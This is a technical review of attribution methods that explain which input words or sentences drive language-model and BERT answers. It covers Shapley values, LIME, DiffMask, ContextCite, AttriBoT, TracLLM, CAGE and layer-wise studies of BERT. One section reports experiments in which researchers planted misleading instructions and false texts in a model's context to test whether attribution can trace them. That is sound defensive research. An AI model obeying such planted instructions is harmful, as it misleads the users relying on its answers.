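$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

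Two words can be added in only two orders. For the product $q \cdot p$, the first word added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each word averages 0.5 over the two orders. The averages are the same when either word alone suffices, because the first word added then contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing.

| | Leave-one-out | Kept alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
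| Both words needed | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either word suffices | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values identify every relevant word here, and they always add up to the total change in the output. But they are identical in the two cases, so a developer can't use them to determine whether the model needed both words or either one was enough. A developer can determine this by using the two cruder tests together.

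A HotpotQA question can combine both patterns. The question about Mother Love Bone needs one sentence that identifies the singer as Andrew Wood and another that names Wood's earlier band, Malfunkshun. If two sentences identify Wood, leave-one-out gives 1 to the Malfunkshun sentence and 0 to the other two. The Malfunkshun sentence completes the evidence in four of the six possible orders of adding the sentences, and each of the others completes it in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

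The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the parts, which for 42 sentences means $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, runs. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the parts instead. Twenty orders of 42 sentences take about 840 runs, but the scores are noisy if too few orders are sampled.

### Fitting a simple model: LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simpler model to the results of many removals. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, LIME runs the original model on random subsets of the input and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros marking which parts were present, and each part's coefficient is its score. The fit gives more weight to subsets close to the full input and uses the Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients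 to exactly zero. The user chooses the number of runs.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) connects this regression to Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it, showed that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if a subset with $|v|$ of the $d$ parts present gets the weight

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, so the linear model must be exact at both. For the product of two words, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 1. The output with either word alone is 0, so each coefficient should also be as close to 0 as possible. The fit is closest when both are 0.5, which matches the Shapley values from the table.

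### Learned masks

Another approach is to find the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction and treat all other words as irrelevant. If either of two words suffices, the search keeps only one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that the search benefits from hindsight. They trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contained more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input always found a single digit, such as one 8, because the network gives the same answer for that digit alone. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s in the full list.

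Their method, DiffMask, trains a second, small network to predict which words are dispensable from the original model's internal vectors. For each word $i$ the small network outputs a mask value $z_i$, which is 1 to keep the word and 0 to remove it. The model then runs again on the altered vectors

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

where $b$ is a replacement vector that DiffMask learns during training, since a vector of zeros may carry information of its own. Training minimizes the number of kept words, on the condition that the model's output distribution stays within a set distance of the original. A yes-or-no mask has no useful gradient, so during training the software draws the mask values at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros. A word's final score is its probability of staying.

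The small network receives the internal vectors only up to a chosen layer. In the digit task, DiffMask kept every digit when given only the input vectors, because nothing in them indicates which digits the question is about. When also given the next layer's vectors, it kept exactly the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues worked out the correct attribution for that layer from the network's design and measured each method's distance from it. The distance was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for both exact search and integrated gradients.

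Another test used a 24-layer BERT model and the question of where the Broncos practiced. DiffMask highlighted "practice" in both sentences and several competing names, which suggests that the model compared the two teams' locations. DiffMask could discard "Santa Clara Marriott", the Broncos' hotel, only after 13 to 16 layers. Two other perturbation methods put most of the attribution on the answer.

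Once trained, DiffMask needs only one run of the model and the small network, but training takes many runs over a whole dataset and produces a mask predictor for only one model. The scores also depend on the small network's accuracy. If it wrongly predicts that a word is needed, the word stays highlighted even though the model did not use it.

### What is special about reading passages

Deleting a word from a passage moves every later word forward, including the answer if it comes later. In the bridge passage, the answer "1932" is the fifth word, followed by "It". If we delete "The", the answer becomes the fourth word and "It" becomes the fifth. If the software still reads the start probability at position five, the value would fall from 0.95 to less than 0.001. Every word before the answer would then look essential, while deleting any word after it would look harmless. In BERT the question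 comes before the passage, so deleting a question word causes the same error. The software must either track the answer's new position or put a replacement token in the gap.

Deleting the answer words causes another problem. A span model can't select "1932" once we have deleted it, so the probability of that answer always falls to zero. The leave-one-out score of "1932" is then its entire original probability, 0.90, regardless of how the model found it. If we replace "1932" with a mask token instead, the model can still select that position, and the score measures whether the surrounding words are enough for it to do so. A language model can write "1932" even when the prompt no longer contains it, so for such models the deletion does give information.

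If the other scores stay the same, deleting the competing answer "six" raises the start probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.997. "Six" therefore gets a negative score, as it did with integrated gradients.

There is no neutral replacement token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) replaces sentences with the token that marks the end of a text. It also tests ReAGent, which fills the gap with words predicted by another language model, RoBERTa, to keep the input similar to ordinary text. But a good prediction can restore the information we meant to remove. For example, if we remove "opened" from "The bridge opened in 1932", the model may predict "opened" again. And if it replaces "1932" with "1931", the passage contains a false answer.

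Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average the response's probability over every token that could stand in the gap and weight each token by how likely it is given the rest of the prompt:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{w} P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ at } i)\; P(w \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

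The prompt keeps its length, and unlikely replacements have little effect on the sum. However, the sum has one term for each token in the model's vocabulary, so calculating it directly would take a great deal of computation.

Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text but can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The answer to who visits San Francisco would then change from Charlie to John, and the attribution would credit the second sentence with information that is partly in the third.

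### ContextCite: random removals and a sparse fit

A language model's prompt can contain hundreds of sentences, so most methods for these models try to reduce the number or cost of the runs. ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts LIME for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. Draw random versions of the context in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. For each version, compute the probability $p$ that the model would write the original response, or a chosen sentence of it.
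3. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model with the Lasso, and use its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all the random versions equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 versions were enough, even for a context of 98 sentences. A response usually depends on only a few sentences, and in theory the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The model can also run on the versions in parallel, and one set of runs is enough for every sentence of the response.

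In one HotpotQA example, Llama-3-70B had to name the artist who worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson. ContextCite gave its highest score, 7.96, to the sentence with the album's release date. The next highest scores went to the sentence that lists King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators (5.17) and the one that introduces the album as a solo work (4.88).

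In tests on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity. It also found more influential sentences than SHAP's weighting did, especially with few runs. Llama-3-8B answered questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles) more accurately when it received only the sentences that ContextCite had selected. ContextCite selected them based on the model's first answer, right or wrong, so the gain suggests that the model had often found the right sentences but used them incorrectly when the others were present.

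The method handles repeated facts poorly. Suppose that any one of $m$ sentences is enough for the answer. A copy then matters only in versions where all the other copies are missing, which happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$. Without the Lasso penalty, the linear model fitted directly to $F$ would give each copy this probability as its score. For two copies the score is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value, but for five copies it is only 0.06, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2. With five copies, about two of 32 random versions would show that a given copy matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble in such cases and suggest setting aside a few runs to check how well the linear model predicts them.

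### AttriBoT: cheaper leave-one-out

AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and makes it cheaper to approximate. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts.

One way to speed up these methods is to reuse earlier computation. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal vectors for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the vectors for the first nine sentences can be reused when the tenth is removed. This saves about half the arithmetic in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice. It doesn't work for BERT, because the vectors at each position depend on the words after it as well as those before it.

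The second shortcut removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. For a HotpotQA context with ten paragraphs and 42 sentences, scoring the paragraphs would take 11 runs. If two paragraphs with four sentences each remain, scoring their sentences takes another nine, for a total of 20 runs instead of 43. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption fails if a paragraph states the crucial fact twice, because the paragraph scores high but both sentences score near zero.

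AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute how likely the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. For more accuracy, the small model can select candidate sentences for the large one to rescore.

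Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and computing the attributions took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. At every level of compute, AttriBoT came closer to the large model's exact leave-one-out scores than the other methods. However, even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would miss both copies of a repeated fact, and a small model's scores are evidence about the large model only to the extent that the two rely on the same parts of the text.

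### TracLLM: searching a long context

TracLLM searches for the $K$ most influential texts in a context that may contain hundreds. It divides the context into a few groups, scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group contains a single text. For 200 texts and $K = 5$, this takes six rounds with at most ten groups each. With Shapley values from 20 random orders, the search needs up to about 1,200 model runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring the 200 texts directly. The later runs are also shorter, because the search has discarded most of the context.

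Wang and colleagues add two adjustments. They average only the largest 20% of a group's gains, and they take the highest score from three methods: leave-one-out, single text contribution and Shapley values. Both changes help find influential texts, but the scores no longer divide credit fairly. In either of the two-word cases, averaging only the larger gain would give each word 1 instead of 0.5, so the scores would again add up to 2.

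In the main tests, the researchers planted misleading material in the context and, after the model answered incorrectly, checked whether each method could find that material. This is an unusually good test of faithfulness because the researchers know what caused the error. The table shows precision (the share of the five highlighted texts that were planted) and average time on Llama-3.1-8B. MuSiQue consists of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

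| Method | MuSiQue, planted instructions | HotpotQA, planted false texts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 in 192 s | 0.27 in 27 s |
| Single text contribution | 0.94 in 4 s | 0.77 in 2 s |
| Shapley values, few orders | 0.68 in 456 s | 0.75 in 146 s |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 in 411 s | 0.74 in 170 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 in 404 s | 0.80 in 135 s |

Wang and colleagues planted five copies of the instruction or five false texts, any one of which could mislead the model, so leave-one-out failed almost completely, as the two-word example predicts. Single text contribution suits this situation and matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in a hundredth of the time. When two planted texts misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, TracLLM found 95% of the planted instructions on MuSiQue, while single text contribution found 14%. Shapley values also reached 0.95 on MuSiQue with 20 orders instead of 5,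 so their lower result in the table came mostly from sampling noise, but the 20 orders took 1,876 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, when $K$ is large enough, TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if the answer needs every one of them or if any one suffices. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases, such as the Malfunkshun example. Ordinary evidence is probably harder to find than planted commands, which attackers write to dominate the model's output.

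### TokenShapley: exact values for a different model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly, but for a simple stand-in rather than the language model. For each token in the context, the method stores a vector that represents the words before that token. When the model writes an answer token, the method finds the stored vectors most similar to the current one, and their tokens vote on what comes next. The payoff is 1 if the vote produces the token that the model wrote and 0 otherwise. Computing the exact values takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the context's length, or to the length itself if only the nearest neighbor votes, as in the experiments.

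A context token can help the vote only if it is identical to the answer token, so no other token can get a positive score. In reading comprehension, the method can therefore highlight the likely source of a copied word but not the clues that led the model to it. For the answer "1932", it can highlight "1932" in the passage but never "opened".

This helps a method score well against human labels of source passages. On QuoteSum, where annotators marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley identified the right passage for 92.5% of Llama-3-8B's examples, compared with 83.9% for a method based on similarity between internal vectors. On Natural Questions, TokenShapley's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only slightly higher than that of ContextCite with 256 runs, at 0.417 compared with 0.412.

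Trinh and colleagues compared all four methods on HotpotQA by removing context. In their table, the drop is how much the response's log-probability falls when the top-scoring part is removed. The correlation measures how well the scores predict the effects of random removals.

| Method | LLaMA 3 8B, drop | Correlation | Qwen 3 8B, drop | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
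| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

TokenShapley's poor results are consistent with its design, since its scores don't depend on how the language model responds to a removal. The ranking of the other methods varies by model. By definition, exact leave-one-out finds the single part whose removal causes the largest drop, so AttriBoT's lower drop on LLaMA must come from its approximations or from differences in the setup. Trinh and colleagues warn that both measures favor methods built on removals, because the drop resembles leave-one-out and the correlation resembles what ContextCite fits.

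### When the model writes reasoning before its answer

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of the input for the final sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the context but may find no source for the second. Even when it removes the source from the context, "born in 1990" remains in the response, and the model can still compute the age from it. This is another either-suffices case, with the model's own restatement as the second copy, although the model might never have written that copy without the source.

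A common workaround is to add up the context's direct scores for every sentence of the response. This gives each sentence equal weight, so a digression counts as much as a step that led to the answer.

Walker and Ewetz instead pass credit back through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, was published in December 2025 and builds on any attribution method that can score all earlier sentences, including those the model wrote itself. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. The results form an attribution graph, in which arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones. An indirect influence is the product of the weights along its path, and a prompt sentence's total score is the sum over all paths to the answer. If the matrix $A$ contains the direct weights, the totals are

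$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends by itself, because no sentence can influence an earlier one. (The paper also displays a sum for a single token which, read literally, includes paths with at most one intermediate stop. The matrix formula counts them all.)

For example, suppose we ask how old the bridge was in 2000. The model first writes "The bridge opened in 1932" and then "It was 68 years old." Using invented weights, say the model's first sentence depends 0.8 on the passage's opening sentence and 0.2 on the question, and its second depends 0.7 on its first and 0.3 on the question. Attributing the final answer directly gives the passage 0 and the question 0.3. CAGE gives the passage $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and the question $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, for a total of 1.

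When the underlying method is leave-one-out, the extra computation can be small. One run without a given sentence gives the probabilities of all later sentences, so $P$ prompt sentences and $G$ generated sentences need about $P + G$ runs.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the sum of direct scores for five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One test used MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts and a further calculation, such as counting the letters in a director's first name. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score, highest first, and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where lower is better. With a leave-one-out method, CAGE lowered the area from 0.305 to 0.230 on Qwen 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.307 on Llama 3 8B. CAGE did better in every such comparison, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and a fact-listing task and 16% on math problems.

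The paper's largest gain, an average of 40%, is less convincing. It comes from a test on math problems with irrelevant sentences added. The test counts how many relevant sentences receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. In the paper's worked example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect result.

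CAGE rescales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1, even if all the measured effects were tiny, so the prompt always receives full credit, including when the model answered from memory. The multiplication also treats each generated sentence as a single unit. If the model had first written "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost six million pounds", the prompt's sentence about the cost would receive part of the credit for the bridge's age. Scoring tokens instead of sentences would reduce this error but require many more runs. For a single-sentence answer with no reasoning before it, CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution.

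## What attributions highlight in the passage

A heat map explains only one answer, so researchers have to categorize and count the highlighted words over many questions to find out whether a model regularly relies on certain kinds of words, such as those next to the answer. Ramnath and colleagues did this in 2020 for every layer of BERT, using layer-wise integrated gradients.

### Counting the top five words in each layer of BERT

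They trained the 12-layer BERT on SQuAD, whose passages have 100 to 300 words, and on DuoRC, whose passages average about 500. The models reached F1 scores of 88.7 on SQuAD and 54.8 on DuoRC. F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, so the lower score means the DuoRC model often answered wrongly.

The researchers first checked which part of the ranking differs between layers. They kept only each layer's two highest scores and compared layers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. On SQuAD it reached 0.72 for the most different pair of layers. When they removed the top two scores and compared the rest, it reached only 0.26. They concluded that a layer's role shows in its few top words, while the other scores are almost uniform. However, the measure exaggerates this contrast. If two layers agree on the top word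 but rank nearly tied second and third words in opposite order, the divergence is 0.5 when the two kept words have equal weight, although the layers hardly differ.

They then took the five highest-scoring words in each layer and counted how many were in the answer span, how many were matching words (question words that also occur in the passage) and how many were supporting words (within five words of the answer). The table gives each group's percentage of the top five. The paper numbers the layers from 0.

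| Layer | SQuAD: answer | Matching | Supporting | DuoRC: answer | Matching | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 23 | 9 | 35 | 18 | 28 |
| 1 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 37 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 34 | 19 | 26 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 11 | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 12 | 36 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 | 31 | 15 | 12 | 35 | 16 | 27 |
| 7 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 41 | 11 | 31 |
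| 8 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 40 | 9 | 22 |
| 9 | 35 | 10 | 13 | 41 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 34 | 11 | 13 | 44 | 6 | 16 |
| 11 | 35 | 12 | 14 | 44 | 6 | 34 |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage and that the later ones focus on the answer and its context. In their example, the question is "Why was Polonia relegated from the country's top flight in 2013?" and the passage says "because of their disastrous financial situation". "Disastrous" and "situation" score high in all six layers they show, the first three and the last three. "Polonia", "relegated" and "because" also score high in the first three, which they take to mean that BERT is connecting the passage to the question. But "because" isn't in the question and is three words before the answer, so by their own definition it is a supporting word.

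### Comparing the counts with chance

The paper doesn't compare these percentages with chance, but we can estimate the chance level roughly. The window around the answer contains ten words, so five words picked at random from a SQuAD passage of 100 to 300 words would include 3% to 10% supporting words on average. The observed 9% to 14% is only modestly higher. In a 500-word DuoRC passage, the chance level is 2%, and the observed 16% to 34% is about 8 to 17 times as high.

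The answer also fills some of the five places, which leaves fewer for other words. Among the highlighted SQuAD words outside the answer, the share of supporting words rises from 13% in the first layer to 21% in the last. The emphasis on supporting words is somewhat stronger by this count than by the raw percentages.

On DuoRC, the supporting words' share stays between 26% and 31% up to layer 7, falls to 16% in layer 10 and jumps to 34% in the last layer. Ramnath and colleagues describe the overall trends on the two datasets as similar, which is true of the answer and the matching words but not of the supporting words. They don't discuss the fall or the jump.

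The paper doesn't report how common matching words are in the passages, so there is no chance level to compare with. In the bridge passage, for example, two of the ten words, "the" and "bridge", also appear in the question "When did the bridge open?", which is 20%. BERT's 23% in the first layer might therefore reflect a strong preference for matching words or none at all, but the decline in later layers is clear.

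A word can also be both matching and supporting. In the Polonia sentence, "in" and "2013" occur in the question and lie within five words of the answer, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts such words. Such words must be common. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) measured the distance from each SQuAD answer to the nearest word in its sentence that also occurs in the question. Its counts imply that a shared word lies inside or directly beside the answer in about 64% of the training questions it classified.

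About 40% of the top five words on SQuAD belong to none of the three groups, in both early and late layers. Some of these are probably punctuation marks, which make up 11% of the top five in the first layer, and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), which make up 13%. Verbs make up 13% and adjectives 12%. The high scores for punctuation surprised Ramnath and colleagues, but De Cao and colleagues found something similar with a different method. In a 24-layer BERT model trained on SQuAD, their learned masks usually discarded punctuation only after the 17th layer. De Cao and colleagues suggest that punctuation helps the model by marking where sentences end.

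The answer's words are highlighted far more often than chance would predict, since they are few but fill between a quarter and a half of the highlighted places. This limits what the heat maps can explain. In a follow-up, *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) note that BERT sometimes highlights only the answer, which doesn't show how the model found it.

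### When BERT matches the question to the passage

A high score for "Polonia" at layer 0 means only that some layer from 0 upwards uses the vector at that position. If BERT compared the question with the passage only in layer 6, "Polonia" could still score high in every layer up to that point, so the early emphasis on matching words doesn't show that BERT does its matching in the early layers. The fall in the matching words' share, mostly between layers 4 and 9, is better evidence of when BERT finishes matching.

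Results from another technique are also consistent with BERT matching the question to the passage in its later layers. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers to detect from each layer's vectors whether a sentence was relevant to the question. For BERT trained on SQuAD, the classifiers improved over successive layers and did best in the higher ones. In the examples they plotted in two dimensions, the vectors for the question words and the relevant sentence moved close together, and then the answer separated from the other words in the last layers. On SQuAD, however, they defined the relevant sentence as the one that contains the answer, so their classifiers may have partly detected the answer instead of a match with the question.

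### Numbers in "how many" questions

Ramnath and colleagues looked separately at questions containing "how many" or "how much" (799 in SQuAD and 310 in DuoRC). They measured the share of the passage's numbers that were among the top five words. On SQuAD, this share rose from 5.6% in layer 0 to 17.7% in layer 10, then fell to 15.5% in layer 11. On DuoRC, it was 12.9%, 21.6% and 22.6% in the same layers.

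When BERT is asked how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made, the answer is "eight", but its later layers also give high scores to "four" and "second". Ramnath and colleagues call such numbers confusing words and expected BERT to deal with them early. Yet BERT's answers exactly matched the correct ones for 87% of quantity questions with several numbers in the passage on SQuAD, and for 53.5% on DuoRC. Its confidence on these SQuAD questions averaged 86.5%, compared with 80.4% on questions that don't ask for a quantity. The researchers leave open how BERT can be so accurate while its later layers emphasize wrong candidates.

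Part of the rise may come from the correct answer, which is also a number and isn't excluded from the ratio. In a passage with six numbers, highlighting only the answer would give a ratio of one sixth, or 16.7%, close to the SQuAD values for the last two layers. The 5.6% in layer 0 would then mean that the answer was in the top five for only a third of the questions.

The answer probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. Over all SQuAD questions, its share of the top five grew by about 7 percentage points between layers 0 and 10, or 0.4 words per question. In a passage with six numbers, the ratio rose over the same layers by the equivalent of 0.7 numbers per question. Either numerical answers gain more than other answers, or wrong numbers enter the top five too, as in the Broncos example. Settling this would require counting the correct number separately from the others.

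Even if wrong numbers do enter, this is compatible with accurate answers. A competing number can lower the answer's probability and still get a high norm, as "six" would in the bridge passage. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* derives a formula for attention weights that also fits the start probabilities of a span model, since both come from a softmax. Suppose a part of the input adds $c_j$ to the score of each candidate $j$. Its contribution to the probability of candidate $s$ is then

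$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j c_j\, p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the probability of candidate $j$ at fraction $t$ of the path from equal scores to the real ones. If "four" raises only its own score, then $c_s$ is 0 for the answer "eight", and the contribution is negative. Its size depends on the probabilities along the whole path. Near the start of the path the candidates are still almost equal, so "four" can receive a large negative score even if its final probability is tiny.

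De Cao and colleagues also found signs that BERT considers several candidate answers. When their model answered wrongly, the learned masks still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. But these masks have to preserve the model's whole output distribution, so they keep any candidate with appreciable probability, whether or not it supports the chosen answer.

Explaining the difference between the scores of "eight" and "four" would be more informative if the attributions keep their sign. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) computes gradients of such differences, but one of its methods takes their norm, so its attributions don't show whether a word favors "eight" or "four".

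### Why supporting words score high

At least four explanations are possible for the emphasis on words near the answer, and more than one may be true.

BERT may really use the local context, and there is good evidence for this from experiments that don't rely on attributions. Shinoda and colleagues found that BERT's F1 on SQuAD was above 90 when the nearest word shared with the question was one or two words from the answer, but only about 82 when it was three or more words away. When they trained BERT only on questions where this word came before the answer, F1 fell from 92 to 72 on questions where it came directly after the answer, but only from 90 to 88 where it came directly before. The smaller training set can't explain such an uneven loss. BERT had evidently learned from the data where answers tend to appear relative to shared words.

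One could test whether the model uses the supporting words in a passage by replacing them and leaving the answer in place. As a control, one would replace ten words elsewhere. If the local context matters, the first change should lower the model's confidence more than the second. Supporting words that also occur in the question should be tested separately, because they might matter anywhere in the passage.

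Attributions could also emphasize words near the answer because of how a span model produces its output. The vector BERT uses to compute a word's start score may draw heavily on the word's neighbors, whether or not the word is the answer. To check this, one could attribute the raw start score of an arbitrary word far from the answer. If its neighbors receive as much attribution as the supporting words around the real answer do, the emphasis is weak evidence of how BERT found the answer.

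Another possible explanation is that the model mixes information between word vectors. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to BERT's inner vectors. The median contribution of a word to the vector at its own position was 31% after the first layer and 11% after the last. Among the other words, the closest neighbors contributed most at every depth. A high score at the position of "opened" in a late layer may therefore be due to information about "1932" stored there, although the experiment used sentence pairs and a BERT model that was not trained in question answering.

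Mixing can't affect layer 0, because each vector it receives still belongs to a single word. On DuoRC, supporting words already have a 28% share there, 14 times the chance level, so the emphasis must have another cause. On SQuAD, their share in layer 0 is within the range expected by chance, and mixing could account for much of the later increase.

Finally, the norm may inflate the scores of supporting words. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares norms with signed averages of a word's component scores. If a word has two component scores, 0.3 and −0.3, their average is 0 but their norm is 0.42. A word next to the answer can lower the answer's probability by making a slightly different span more likely, such as "in 1932" instead of "1932". Repeating the BERT study with signed sums would require changing only one step of the algorithm and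 would show how many supporting words actually raise the answer's probability.

### Coreference and comparison questions

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) specifies in advance which words a model should use to answer two kinds of questions, instead of counting whatever the model highlights. It also checks the attributions against edited versions of the same questions.

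For comparison questions, such as which of two films came out earlier, the expected words are those in the question that express the comparison, such as "earlier", and the edit replaces them with an opposite, such as "later". Coreference questions require the reader to work out whom a word like "he" refers to. For "Who was born in Hawaii?", with the passage "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii", the expected words are the passage's mentions of Obama, including "He". The researchers edited 100 coreference examples by hand, inserting a sentence that changes the correct answer.

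They trained four sizes of BERT and the large version of RoBERTa, a related model with different training data. For each question, they computed attributions only for the start of the answer, using integrated gradients with norms and leave-one-out with a mask token. They counted an attribution as agreeing with the edits if the model answered both versions correctly and the expected words scored significantly higher on average than a set of other words. The table shows F1 before and after editing, and the percentage of questions with agreement for integrated gradients (IG) and leave-one-out (LOO).

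| Model | Comparison F1 | IG | LOO | Coreference F1 | IG | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 → 98.9 | 34 | 67 | 92.0 → 70.7 | 33 | 70 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 → 93.1 | 34 | 66 | 86.2 → 50.8 | 13 | 58 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 → 91.8 | 84 | 69 | 82.5 → 39.2 | 21 | 43 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 → 96.5 | 82 | 42 | 74.0 → 35.8 | 82 | 36 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 → 45.3 | 86 | 16 | 67.2 → 29.4 | 83 | 33 |

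All the models except BERT-small did well on the edited comparison questions, but all five did much worse on the edited coreference questions. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that most of the models carry out the comparison but don't follow the chain of references. Even for comparison, the models had mostly learned particular words. When the edits used expressions absent from the training questions, such as "less junior" for "younger", RoBERTa-large's F1 fell to 77.

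Integrated gradients agrees with the edits more often for small models than for large ones, while leave-one-out shows the opposite pattern. The researchers offer two explanations: integrated gradients may not reliably capture what the models do, or its scores may be faithful and relying on the expected words may be a weakness. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", which are common in the training data, but to only 28% of the others.

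These two percentages suggest that BERT-small usually answered as if every question asked for the earlier or older item. The common words appeared 2.1 times as often in training as all the others together. If the test questions have the same mix, the model should get 68% of the originals right, and 47% after editing reverses the mix. Both predictions are close to the F1 scores in the table. Masking "earlier" wouldn't change such a model's answer, even where replacing it with "later" would. This could explain why leave-one-out so rarely highlights the word in BERT-small.

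The agreement percentages must refer only to questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, since BERT-small could not otherwise reach 86%. In each of these comparison questions, replacing the word changed the model's answer, so the word mattered. Yet integrated gradients often fails to single it out in the largest models, and leave-one-out often fails in the smallest. A question may contain only one comparison word, so the significance test can easily miss a real difference. The coreference percentages are also uncertain, because they come from at most 100 questions and, for the weaker models, probably only a few dozen.

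The models' low scores on edited coreference questions suggest that they rely on something other than resolving coreference. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a simple rule that picks the passage sentence with the most words in common with the question and then a name of the expected type. The rule reached an F1 of 27 on SQuAD and only 21.5 on the coreference dataset, where BERT-small reached 51. The models may partly rely on word matching and answer type, but a rule this simple can't account for their performance.

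### What language models' attributions select

Studies of language models often score whole sentences, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that users can treat high-scoring parts of the context as citations. One sentence often contains the answer, supporting words and matching words, so a sentence score can't separate them.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied single words and attention heads, the transformer components that let one position draw information from others. They changed facts in passages, for example placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so that a model could get the answer only from the text. They then replaced the outputs of individual heads with those from a run on an unrelated passage and question. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, replacing about ten heads lowered the answer's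 average probability to below 0.05.

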